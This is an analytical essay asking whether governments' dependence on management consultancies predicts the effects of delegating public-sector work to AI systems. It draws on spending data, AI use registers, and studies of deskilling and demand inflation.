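# What governments' dependence on consultancies predicts about delegating work to AI systems

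## What governments buy from consultancies and what they now hand to AI systems

A consultancy is an outside firm that a public body pays to advise it on a defined piece of work for a limited time. Governments have bought such advice for decades, on work ranging from reorganising a ministry to moving a paper service online. Critics say the habit has eroded governments' own expertise, made it less clear who is responsible when things go wrong, and made it hard to stop using the firms. A public body is dependent on an outside supplier when it can no longer do a task, judge the work or move it elsewhere without that supplier.

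Governments now hand similar work to AI systems. These are software that drafts, analyses, recommends or acts in place of a person, today usually built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text and produces more of it). Vendors are the companies that supply these systems or the models they are built on. The writer Ted Chiang has compared AI with McKinsey, one of the best-known consultancies. Whether the similarity between AI and consulting supports a forecast depends on what governments were buying, what they are now delegating, and why the troubles with consultancies arose.

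### Consultancy and its relatives

The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, sorts outside help into four categories. *Lessons learned* (2025), a study by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives their definitions as of August 2025.

| Category | What the public body gets | Time limited? | Inside the organisation's structure? | Part of everyday work? |
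|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Advice on options, or on putting a solution into practice | Yes | No | No |
| Professional services | Services that are mostly not advice, or routine advice, such as day-to-day legal work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Managed services and outsourcing | A supplier runs all or part of a process, such as IT support | No | No | Yes |
| Contingent labour | Contractors and agency staff who fill ordinary posts | No | Yes | Yes |

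The UK government's *Consultancy Playbook* (2022), its guide for officials who hire these firms, describes the first category as "advice to fill a knowledge gap". A lawyer who answers a ministry's routine questions every week gives advice but does not count as a consultant, because her work is part of the ministry's ordinary operations.

The four categories are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A department may hire one firm to design, manage and deliver a whole digital programme, so that a single contract covers three of them. The Home Office told the auditors that its highest-value consultancy engagement was a £51 million mobile communications programme, which includes services not traditionally called consultancy. Consultants also increasingly work in "blended teams" with civil servants, which makes it harder to say that they work outside the organisation. Some departments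 ignore the Cabinet Office's definitions. In one kind of doubtful case, UK government guidance on spending controls has let organisations classify a contract by price, as a managed service if it was under £10 million and as outsourcing if it was larger.

Much of central government's consultancy spending goes on help with carrying out projects, and only some of it on advice about what policy to adopt. One commercial data platform classed 44% of the spending in 2022-23 as management and transformation work, 20% as property advice and 17% as technology. Another classed 46% as project portfolio management. Officials seem content with the work, since 86% of the 48 who answered the question in the National Audit Office's survey called consultants' contribution valuable. But the survey went to commercial teams and people responsible for hiring consultants, who are probably less likely than others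 to call the hiring a waste.

### What it costs

HM Treasury, the finance ministry, puts central government's spending on consultants at about £1.36 billion for 2022-23, down from £1.57 billion the year before. The National Audit Office found that government has no clear picture of how much it spends. It compared four sources that officials use for 2022-23. Departments' annual reports add up to £1.34 billion, and their returns to the Treasury add up to £1.36 billion. The total is £1.68 billion in data from Oxygen Finance, a company that classifies published invoices, and £2.23 billion in Jaggaer, software that draws on the government's own purchasing records.

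The trend in consultancy spending is even less certain than its level. Between 2017-18 and 2022-23, before adjusting for inflation, spending grew by 2% according to the Treasury returns and by 59% according to Jaggaer's data. Any argument from these totals that British government relies on consultants more than it used to therefore depends on the choice of dataset.

According to Civil Service World's *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, warned that loose definitions may let departments relabel their spending instead of reducing it. Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told the MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that "we do know how much we are spending on consultancy", since the annual accounts set it out. The accounts do give an official figure, but its accuracy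 depends on how each department classifies its own spending.

The dispute now extends to the government's promise to halve consultancy spending. *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall's consultancy habit* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports the government's claim that it cut this spending by over £600 million in 2024-25, to a five-year low. The article contrasts that claim with data from Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts and invoices. According to Tussell's data, central government's consultancy spending rose by more than £150 million in Labour's first twelve months.

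France offers a limited comparison. The National Audit Office credits a French procurement unit and an in-house consulting agency with helping to cut the state's consultancy spending by €191 million between 2021 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, Britain saved about £250 million according to Treasury returns, or spent about £120 million more according to Jaggaer. The French figure deserves the same caution until we know how French ministries classify their contracts.

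### What governments delegate to AI systems

To delegate a task is to hand it over while remaining answerable for the result. Much of what officials now delegate to AI is the reading and writing that takes up a policy adviser's day. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the British tools as they stood in early 2025. Redbox, which summarised submissions and other policy papers, had more than 1,000 users across two departments. Consult groups and summarises the public's replies to government consultations, and the government says it does this a thousand times faster than human analysts. Another British tool writes first drafts of fraud risk assessments from a defined set of documents, according to the OECD's entry on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the UK's scheme for publishing such uses.

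Canadian departments have similar assistants for drafting, summarising and writing code, and some have tried AI for legal research. Other Canadian systems are used on individual cases. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes one that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and another that picks out unemployment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing.

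Three governments publish lists of their AI systems. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a register of over 400 systems from 42 institutions, and Das and colleagues counted 409. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, so most have no entry. Of the listed systems, 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. Civil servants had built 43% in-house and outside vendors had built 38%, with Microsoft well ahead of any other vendor. The count of 409 is the latest available. The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026, and its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded in June that a draft was under way.

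The American list is much longer. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 use cases, with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies exempt from reporting. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive reports that the total grew by 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. They agree on the total for 2025 but use different totals for 2024, 1,757 and roughly 2,100 respectively. Brookings adds that some of the growth probably reflects clearer instructions on what to report. It also found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies had said who developed them, so even a pilot that an agency builds itself may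 end up being run by a supplier.

*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the UK had published 125 records by April 2026, after making publication compulsory for central government in 2025. That is about a thirtieth of the US total, but the ratio doesn't show how much AI each government uses. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* limits the scheme to tools that affect decisions about the public or deal with the public directly, so an assistant that drafts internal briefings can fall outside it. None of the three lists measures volume of use, and one entry may be a chatbot that a whole department uses every day or a trial with a handful of staff.

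### AI that advises and AI that decides

These uses fall into two groups, each with a different precedent. An AI system that summarises evidence, proposes options or drafts a paper for an official who then decides is doing an adviser's job, so the natural comparison is a consultancy. When the system settles a claim, blocks a transaction or routes a case without a person making the decision, it resembles an outsourced operation, the third row of the table above.

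Many systems fall between giving advice and doing the work themselves. Das and colleagues sorted the systems in the Canadian register into those that inform, predict, recommend an action or automate a task. Systems that inform are plainly advisory, and those that automate a task mostly are not. A model that scores parcels for risk at the border leaves the decision with an officer, but the score determines which parcels the officer is likely to open.

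American rules classify an AI use as "high-impact" if it serves as "the principal basis" for certain consequential outcomes. In the 2025 inventory, 445 uses, or 12.3%, carried that label. The Biden administration's test was wider and included AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings identified 32 uses that had special status under the Biden-era rules but not in the 2025 inventory, including AI that triages threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, which could apply even if the system had not changed.

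An AI system listed as advisory can also end up making the decisions, if nobody has time to read its advice before acting on it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributed the view in its title to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department in October 2026. Canada may face the same problem. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reported a plan to spend that sum on AI for departments and services while the government shrinks the public service by 10% by 2029. The US inventory already includes plans to give AI sensitive functions of government (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*).

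Most of the lessons people draw from consultancies are about advice, so they apply to AI as an adviser. They include the claim that officials lose their own judgment, the effect of price on how much advice officials ask for, the difficulty of checking that advice, and the worry about whose interests shape it. Lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that an unhappy buyer stays, applies both to AI that advises and to AI that makes decisions or runs services. It should matter more where the AI runs a service that cannot stop for a month. Accountability and taking work back in-house also concern both uses, but on accountability, consultancies are a precedent only for AI that advises, and outsourcing is the better guide for AI that decides.

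An AI drafting assistant gives advice as a consultant does, but even this match is imperfect. Under the Cabinet Office's tests, a consultant's work has an end date and stays out of everyday business. A drafting assistant has no natural end date, and officials use it for everyday business; 86% of the systems on the Canadian register serve staff inside government.

The markets for consultancy and AI are also merging. The UK's Government Commercial Agency (2026) has told suppliers that its planned consultancy agreement will include a way of charging for services "automated by proprietary technology rather than just human labour". In August 2026, Markson (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office signs up ‘AI-led’ professional services firm* that the Cabinet Office had given a £1.7 million contract to Guidehouse, which describes itself as AI-led. A department can therefore buy a consultancy's AI without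 signing a contract for AI, and the spending may be recorded as consultancy, as AI, or as neither.

### How to forecast from a likeness

A forecast by analogy takes an effect seen in one case and expects it in another that resembles the first. The resemblance alone proves little. An electric car looks much like a petrol car, and it would be sensible to predict from the old car that the new one will wear out its tyres, and silly to predict that it will give off exhaust fumes. Weight and friction are still there; the burning fuel is gone. A lesson from consultancies carries over to AI in the same way, only if whatever caused the effect is present in the new case. Four questions test for that:

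1. Is the effect established for consultancies?
2. What causes it?
3. Is that cause present with AI?
4. What does direct evidence about AI show?

If the answer to the first question is no, there is no lesson to carry over, however often people repeat it. If the answer to the third is no, the analogy gives no reason to expect the effect, though AI might still cause the same trouble in another way. The fourth question is needed because of that possibility, and good direct evidence should override the analogy wherever the two disagree.

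One minor lesson to test is that consultants are poor value as stopgaps. Departments and consultants both told the National Audit Office that consultants add less value when government uses them simply as temporary workers in busy periods. The firms had no commercial motive to admit this, which makes it more credible, but it is opinion from interviews and nobody put a figure on it. The likeliest cause is the fee, because the department pays a specialist's rate for an extra pair of hands. That cause is largely missing with AI, since a vendor does not usually charge a specialist's premium when its system summarises a routine file, so the lesson fails at the third question. Das and colleagues found that many Canadian entries justify an AI system by backlogs and workload, which shows that departments are using AI as a stopgap. But those entries record the results each department hoped for, so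 they don't show whether the systems were value for money. Someone who still expects AI to be a poor stopgap needs a different reason, and the first to examine is the staff time spent checking its output.

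## Whether relying on outside advice weakens officials' own judgment

Checking a consultant's report or an AI system's output takes skill as well as time. The best-known criticism of consultancies is that governments that buy in expertise lose their own, including the skill needed to check the work. Critics call this hollowing out. If AI has the same effect, officials will get worse at supervising it the more they use it.

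### The hollowing-out argument

The economist Mariana Mazzucato and her University College London colleague Rosie Collington made the argument in *The Big Con* (2023), their book on the consulting industry. They wanted to know what happens to an organisation that is "not learning by doing because someone else is doing the doing", a line that IEDP, a publisher on executive education, quotes in its review of the book. The argument has four steps:

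1. Politicians come to think that government is bad at doing things, so they stop investing in its staff and hand work to outside firms.
2. Officials who no longer do the work stop learning from it. The supplier's staff learn instead.
3. The public body becomes a worse client. Its officials struggle to specify the next job, to judge the bids and to recognise poor work.
4. Since the body can now neither do the work nor judge it well, it buys more, and the process starts again.

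In an interview with Spencer Green, *How Consultants Mangle Government*, Mazzucato summed up the argument as "the less you do, the less you learn", and compared the result to addiction. The argument is alarming because the process repeats. A department could cope with losing some skill once, but not if each loss leads it to buy more advice and lose more skill.

The third step concerns what people in procurement call an intelligent client, which is a buyer who knows enough about the work to specify it, supervise it and reject it. In the podcast episode *The Consequences of Leaving Tech to the Private Sector*, Collington told Paris Marx about a buyer who fell short of this. Copenhagen's regional government signed a five-year partnership with IBM to develop AI for its health service. The partnership folded after a few years, and people who had worked on it told the press that they had been unable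 to evaluate IBM's claims. So even a public body that never intends to build such a system needs some staff who understand how one works.

The client in the Copenhagen story lacked the necessary skill, but the story doesn't show that outsourcing took it away. A regional health authority may never have employed people who could assess a medical AI system. The same doubt applies to the wider argument. Mazzucato told Green that consultancies benefited from a decline in public capacity that goes beyond consulting. If weak departments hire more consultants, weakness and the use of consultants will be correlated even where the consultants did no damage.

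Mazzucato also limits the claim. She told Green that advising from the sidelines, for instance on how a government should organise its catering, is different from performing one of its core functions. Her examples of performing core functions include Deloitte's work on Britain's Covid test-and-trace system and the American health insurance website healthcare.gov, which private contractors built. Much of that work is outsourcing under the Cabinet Office's definitions. The argument is therefore stronger when a firm runs something for years than when it only writes a report.

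### Managers and consultants in English hospitals

If consultants replace in-house expertise, organisations that spend more on them should end up with fewer managers. *Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) tested this on English public hospital trusts, which run hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). The study followed an average of 125 trusts a year from 2008-09 to 2013-14, giving 641 yearly observations. It took each trust's spending on consultants from its published accounts, and the number and type of its managers from workforce records and a commercial database of NHS managers.

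They also counted separately the managers whose jobs resemble a consultant's, such as those who plan, design or change how other people work. These internal consultants made up about 16% of managers, and all managers made up about 2.2% of staff.

A simple comparison could not show whether management numbers affect consultancy spending or the reverse, because a trust might hire managers to supervise its consultants. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore predicted each trust's management numbers from other factors, such as local competition between hospitals, and related the predicted numbers to consultancy spending (two-stage estimates). They then estimated the effects in both directions at once (three-stage estimates). The table gives their coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

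| Relationship | Two-stage estimate | Three-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of managers, as a share of staff, on consultancy spending | 34.4 (19.9) | 170.0 (29.5) |
| Effect of internal consultants, as a share of managers, on consultancy spending | −4.23 (1.63) | −18.5 (3.1) |
| Effect of consultancy spending on managers, as a share of staff | – | −0.009 (0.015) |
| Effect of consultancy spending on internal consultants, as a share of managers | – | 0.066 (0.210) |

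Trusts with more managers spent more on consultants. The model uses the logarithm of spending, so a coefficient of 34.4 means that a trust with a tenth more managers than average would spend about 8% more. Trusts where internal consultants made up a larger share of managers spent less. Five more internal consultants per hundred managers went with about 19% lower spending. The percentages in the article's own text are smaller and do not follow from its coefficients. The evidence is stronger for the link between internal consultants and lower spending, because the two-stage estimate for all managers is significant only at the loosest conventional level, p < 0.1. The size of both links is less certain than their direction, because the three-stage estimates are four or five times as large.

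Before any adjustment, trusts with proportionately more managers spent less on consultants, with a correlation of −0.28. Hospital size probably explains this, because large hospitals spend more on everything and have fewer managers per employee. The positive link for managers as a whole therefore depends on getting the statistical adjustments right. Kirkpatrick and colleagues predicted manager numbers partly from each trust's earlier consultancy spending, which could easily affect current spending in other ways.

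The third row has the strongest evidence against hollowing out. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no significant effect of consultancy spending on the number of managers, and they conclude that consultants were not replacing them. But managers' average share of staff was only 0.022, so a standard error of 0.015 is very large. Taken at face value, the 95% range for the effect of doubling consultancy spending runs from losing every manager to employing about 60% more. The data don't support the claim that consultants replaced managers, but they can't rule it out. The estimate also relates spending to manager numbers in the same year, whereas Mazzucato and Collington describe a decline over decades.

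The study also counts managers without measuring their skill. A hospital could keep all its managers while they gradually forgot how to plan a new ward because consultants always did it for them. Manager numbers could even rise during hollowing out if the new managers spent their time commissioning and supervising consultants. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add that NHS managers may be a special case, since they have little power compared with doctors and may hire consultants to strengthen their position.

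The finding on internal consultants does fit one part of Mazzucato and Collington's loop. It suggests that an organisation with the right expertise in-house buys less of it from outside, as an intelligent client would. But rivalry could produce the same pattern, because internal consultants have a reason to keep competitors out, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues take that explanation seriously. Consultancy spending in these trusts almost trebled over the six years, but lost skill is only one possible cause. Another is that one purchase tends to lead to the next.

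The claim that buying advice from consultancies weakens officials' own judgment is plausible but unproven. The proposed cause is that officials lose practice, and researchers can look for the same loss in officials who delegate work to AI, whether or not consultancies ever weakened anyone's judgment.

### Whether AI takes practice away

Officials use AI assistants for everyday work, with no end date, so AI could take away far more practice than a consultancy does. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector workers in several countries, found that 68% had used generative AI at work. In the UK, the share rose from 22% in 2023 to 55%. In the EU, 65% used it, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Many public bodies may therefore not know which tasks their staff have stopped doing themselves.

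There is another reason to expect AI to replace more staff than the hospital findings suggest. Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain their result partly by the fact that managers choose the consultants and are unlikely to hire their own replacements. With AI, a finance ministry can both buy the system and cut the posts. Canada's plan combines investment in AI with cuts to the public service, so officials there might not have the protection that hospital managers had.

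### What happens when the AI is switched off

Someone who does worse without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may not be trying as hard. An official who has lost a skill needs practice, and one who never learned it needs training. One who isn't trying as hard may do well when the result matters.

The most widely reported evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the study could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.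 They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the comparison was not randomised and other things also changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra work might have left doctors hurried or tired, and so finding less. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not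 fall.

A Norwegian trial makes Osmani's suggestion more likely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

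The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. They point to an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was in use. Doctors used to waiting for the machine's marker might search less carefully on days without AI and recover the old habit later. They would be making less effort, or at least paying less attention, but would not have lost the ability to recognise a growth.

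The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could hide a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The evidence is weakest for the outcome people fear most, which is that experts lose an established skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

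Reduced effort is easier to see in experiments too short for people to forget anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. Liu and colleagues then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

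Part of that gap came from the design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved too few of the practice problems, and AI helped weak participants to pass. They corrected this in a second trial by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and people without AI solving 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Scores were lowest among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Participants also had little reason to persevere, since their pay did not depend on getting anything right.

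Where pay did depend on performance, the harm did not appear. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a task quite like an official's. Participants received an email from a boss, read several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among the more educated.

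Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used it earlier did no worse than the rest, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Heavy AI use was associated with good unaided answers only among people who had also put effort into the task. But the questions were about the same business problem, so participants could have done well by remembering the diagnosis the AI had helped them reach. The result shows that people can learn about a case from an AI adviser, but not whether they would diagnose the next case any better.

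The clearest evidence of harm concerns skills that people never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap in scores was in debugging, finding out why a program fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

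Most of these programmers had at least seven years' experience, so experience did not protect them when the material was new. How they used AI seemed to matter more. Four people who had the AI write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and solved their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were tiny and participants chose their own methods, so the differences are only suggestive. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents that do the whole task, because the user doesn't have to think about what to ask.

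### What anyone knows about officials

None of the experiments above tested public officials, and the research on officials does not measure whether their judgment weakens. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that dependence on AI can erode a government's expertise until it can no longer take the work back. They call this failure by success because early gains in efficiency encourage governments to go further. Their experiment, however, measured how British citizens react to descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions, not whether officials' skills decline. People who read about the risk of irreversible dependence reported less trust and a weaker sense of control.

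*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) similarly argues that caseworkers might lose their skills as they leave more of each case to an AI assistant, but it does not measure this. The most useful missing study would give some policy teams an AI assistant and others none, and a year later have all of them assess a flawed briefing without AI.

### An illustrative model of skill

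Since nobody has run that study, some arithmetic helps to show what the practice argument implies. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

**Skill next year = (1 − d) × skill now + g × the share of work done unaided**

Here *d* is the fraction of a skill that fades in a year, and *g* is the amount that someone gains from a year of unaided work. If both are 0.1, an experienced official who starts with a skill of 1 and does all her work unaided stays at 1, because the gain replaces the loss. If she does 60% of it unaided, her skill after a year is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.96. If she does only 10% unaided, it is 0.91. The table continues the calculation and adds a recruit who starts with no skill.

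| Share of work done unaided | Experienced official after 5 years | Experienced official after 10 years | Experienced official eventually | Recruit after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The model holds the unaided share fixed, so it leaves out the loop in Mazzucato and Collington's argument, in which officials hand over more work as they become less able to do it. If the unaided share is instead always 0.6 times an official's current skill, her skill falls by 4% every year and never levels off. After five years it is 0.82, close to the 0.84 in the table, but after twenty years it is 0.44, against 0.65 with a fixed share. Even with a perfect measure of skill, it would be hard to tell from a six-year study, like the one of English hospitals, whether the loss will level off.

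The model also assumes that people learn nothing from work they do with help, which is surely too pessimistic. Civil servants in a blended team can learn from the consultants, and the Argentine participants seem to have learned something from the AI. If people learn half as much from aided work as from unaided work, an official who does 10% of her work unaided is at 0.82 after five years instead of 0.63. How much people learn from their adviser therefore matters about as much as how much work they hand over. How much they learn probably depends on whether they ask for explanations or only for answers.

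Other omissions could change the result in either direction. An hour on a hard case gives officials more practice than an hour of filing, and training can replace some of what daily work no longer teaches. Officials may also learn new skills, such as directing an AI system, that partly make up for the ones they lose.

### Why junior staff matter most

After five years in the model, an experienced official who does 10% of the work unaided has about three-quarters of the skill of one who does 60% unaided. A recruit with the same habits has only a sixth, because the recruit had no earlier skill to draw on. The organisation may not notice this lack of skill for some years, while people who trained before AI are still there to catch mistakes. Problems would appear when they retire and are replaced by people who have never done the work themselves.

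Interviews in other occupations suggest that some junior staff worry that relying on AI will weaken their skills. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of how recruiters use generative AI, describes junior recruiters who feared that they could not do parts of their job without it. Some knew that having ChatGPT research a candidate's field meant not learning about it themselves. Others used AI to learn new skills. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) studied people who keep computer systems running. They describe how beginners become experts through routine work and troubleshooting, and found that AI lets users skip many of the early stages. Both studies rely on what people said about their skills, not on tests of them.

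Consultants and AI assistants seem to take work from officials at different levels. Lord Agnew, a British minister, complained in 2020 that consultancies infantilise the civil service by "depriving our brightest people of opportunities" to work on its hardest problems, Impakter reports. AI assistants have begun with summaries, first drafts and sorting public comments, which departments give to beginners. A government that uses both could leave its newest and its best staff with too little practice.

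Beginners also have the strongest reason to use AI. In the Argentine experiment, the less educated participants gained the most from it. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of customer-support staff in which AI raised the output of novices by 30% or more and barely helped the most experienced. A manager who considers only short-term output would therefore give AI to the people with the most left to learn.

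### When losing a skill does no harm

Accountants who use software do less arithmetic by hand than their predecessors did. It doesn't matter if they are slower at it, because the software is there whenever they need it and they can judge a set of accounts without adding up every column. Losing a skill becomes a problem if the tool can fail at a bad moment, or if people need the skill to tell whether the tool is right.

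The same two conditions matter in the colonoscopy debate. If AI helps doctors find more growths and is always available, a patient has little reason to care how well the doctor would do without it. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, the computer scientist Catherine Menon said that a cyber-attack could take the AI away without warning. Another computer scientist, Allan Tucker, raised the possibility that a biased system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

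Government officials would lose very little if they could no longer do much of the work that AI now does, such as sorting 10,000 replies to a public consultation into piles. But they need to know the subject well enough to notice when a summary leaves out the one objection that would defeat the policy. They must also bother to look, since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The skill worth protecting is that of an "intelligent client", who can judge work done by others. A department that lets this skill go risks being unable to hire or retrain people later.

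Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people don't keep that skill when AI does all the work, at least among programmers. Their quiz tested whether people could read code, understand it and find its faults, the abilities someone needs to supervise an AI programmer. It left out questions about writing code, partly because AI makes that ability less important. The people who had used AI did worse on the quiz. Those who did the work themselves and asked AI only for explanations kept most of the benefits of both practice and AI help. A department could copy them by having recruits write the first draft and then use AI to question it, although the evidence for that method comes from a quiz taken by seven programmers.

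## How a low price changes the demand for advice

A hospital's spending on consultants can keep growing even if its managers lose no skill. One purchase of advice may lead to the next, whatever the results. Researchers call this demand inflation. If AI has the same effect, its low price could strengthen it, because cost is one of the main things that keep officials from asking for more advice.

### Why hospitals kept buying

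In *The management consultancy effect* (2022), Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for demand inflation in 120 English hospital trusts over four years. Each trust spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants, roughly the salaries of 20 managers or 35 senior nurses according to the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*. Trusts that had spent heavily on consultants continued to do so, although the consultants had not made them more efficient. PolicyBristol's briefing on the study, *A consultancy habit?*, puts the loss of efficiency at 3.5% to 8%, depending on the measure. A minority of trusts did improve.

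That range comes from an earlier paper on the same trusts, *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, as Sturdy and Kirkpatrick explain in an article about their research. In that paper, they and their colleagues measured efficiency in two ways. They compared each trust's costs with the national average for the same mix of treatments, on an index where 100 is average. They also divided each trust's total spending by its number of beds. On both measures, higher spending on consultants went with lower efficiency.

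The size of the loss is much less certain. In the earlier paper, every £100,000 spent on consultants was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the cost index and about £880 in total costs. For a trust with average consultancy spending, that comes to 1.2 points on the index, or about £10,600 a year. But an average trust spent around £325 million in total, so £10,600 is about 0.003% of its costs. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.5% to 8% range, whose low end is roughly a thousand times larger. If the lower figure is right, the trusts lost far more to consultants' fees than to any inefficiency that followed.

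Consultants may not have caused the inefficiency. Tamzen Isacsson, chief executive of the Management Consultancies Association, the firms' trade body, replied to Sturdy and Kirkpatrick that struggling trusts may be more likely to seek outside help. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had tested for this and found that consultancy spending in one year predicted inefficiency in the next, even after they allowed for how efficient the trust already was, while inefficiency did not significantly predict consultancy spending. Their tests make Isacsson's explanation less likely, but something else could still cause both the spending and the inefficiency. A trust preparing for a merger, for example, might hire consultants and also have an expensive year. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that their model fits the data too closely to have left out much of importance, but including each trust's efficiency in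 the previous year would produce a close fit anyway.

Demand inflation is also hard to distinguish from a lasting need. Large trusts and teaching hospitals spent more on consultants, and a hospital with a long building programme might need advice every year. Repeated buying is evidence of demand inflation only if it exceeds what such needs would explain, and four years of data give little chance to separate the two.

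If NHS trusts had a habit of hiring consultants, they could at least partly break it. *Consultancy.uk*'s report *Higher consulting spending makes NHS trusts less efficient, study suggests* quotes a spokesman who said trusts spent £263 million a year on consultancies, down £150 million since 2013, and described efforts to make them cut costs. The article also says consultancies found new work in regional plans to reorganise the health service, so some of the demand may have moved there.

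### Which causes apply to AI

Sturdy and Kirkpatrick do not know why trusts kept hiring consultants. They suggest that the firms' high status, promotional work and close relationships with clients may have contributed. Managers may also like advisers who are available at once, promise efficiency and rarely challenge the people paying them.

AI is even more readily available than consultants. A department normally has to define a project and choose a firm before a consultant can start, whereas an AI assistant answers in seconds. An official with only a vague worry can have a ten-page paper about it the same afternoon.

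Selling AI systems is only partly like selling consultancy. A consultant working inside a ministry can notice another problem and offer to solve it. An AI vendor has to persuade an agency to buy its product, but officials can then ask more questions without anyone selling to them. Those extra questions add to the vendor's income only if it charges for use rather than a flat fee.

The adviser's status probably matters less with AI. A famous firm's name can help a minister defend an unpopular decision, but an AI-written paper has little of that authority. Officials may, however, gain status from using AI at all. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reports that Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the US Transportation Department, told officials that the worst thing they could do was "not be innovative". That kind of pressure may lead people to use AI where it adds little.

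These causes make demand inflation plausible for AI, but there is little direct evidence of it. Governments' figures for users and messages show that people use the tools, but not whether using them creates further demand. A trial that gave an AI assistant to only some policy teams could also test this, if it counted how much analysis each team requested.

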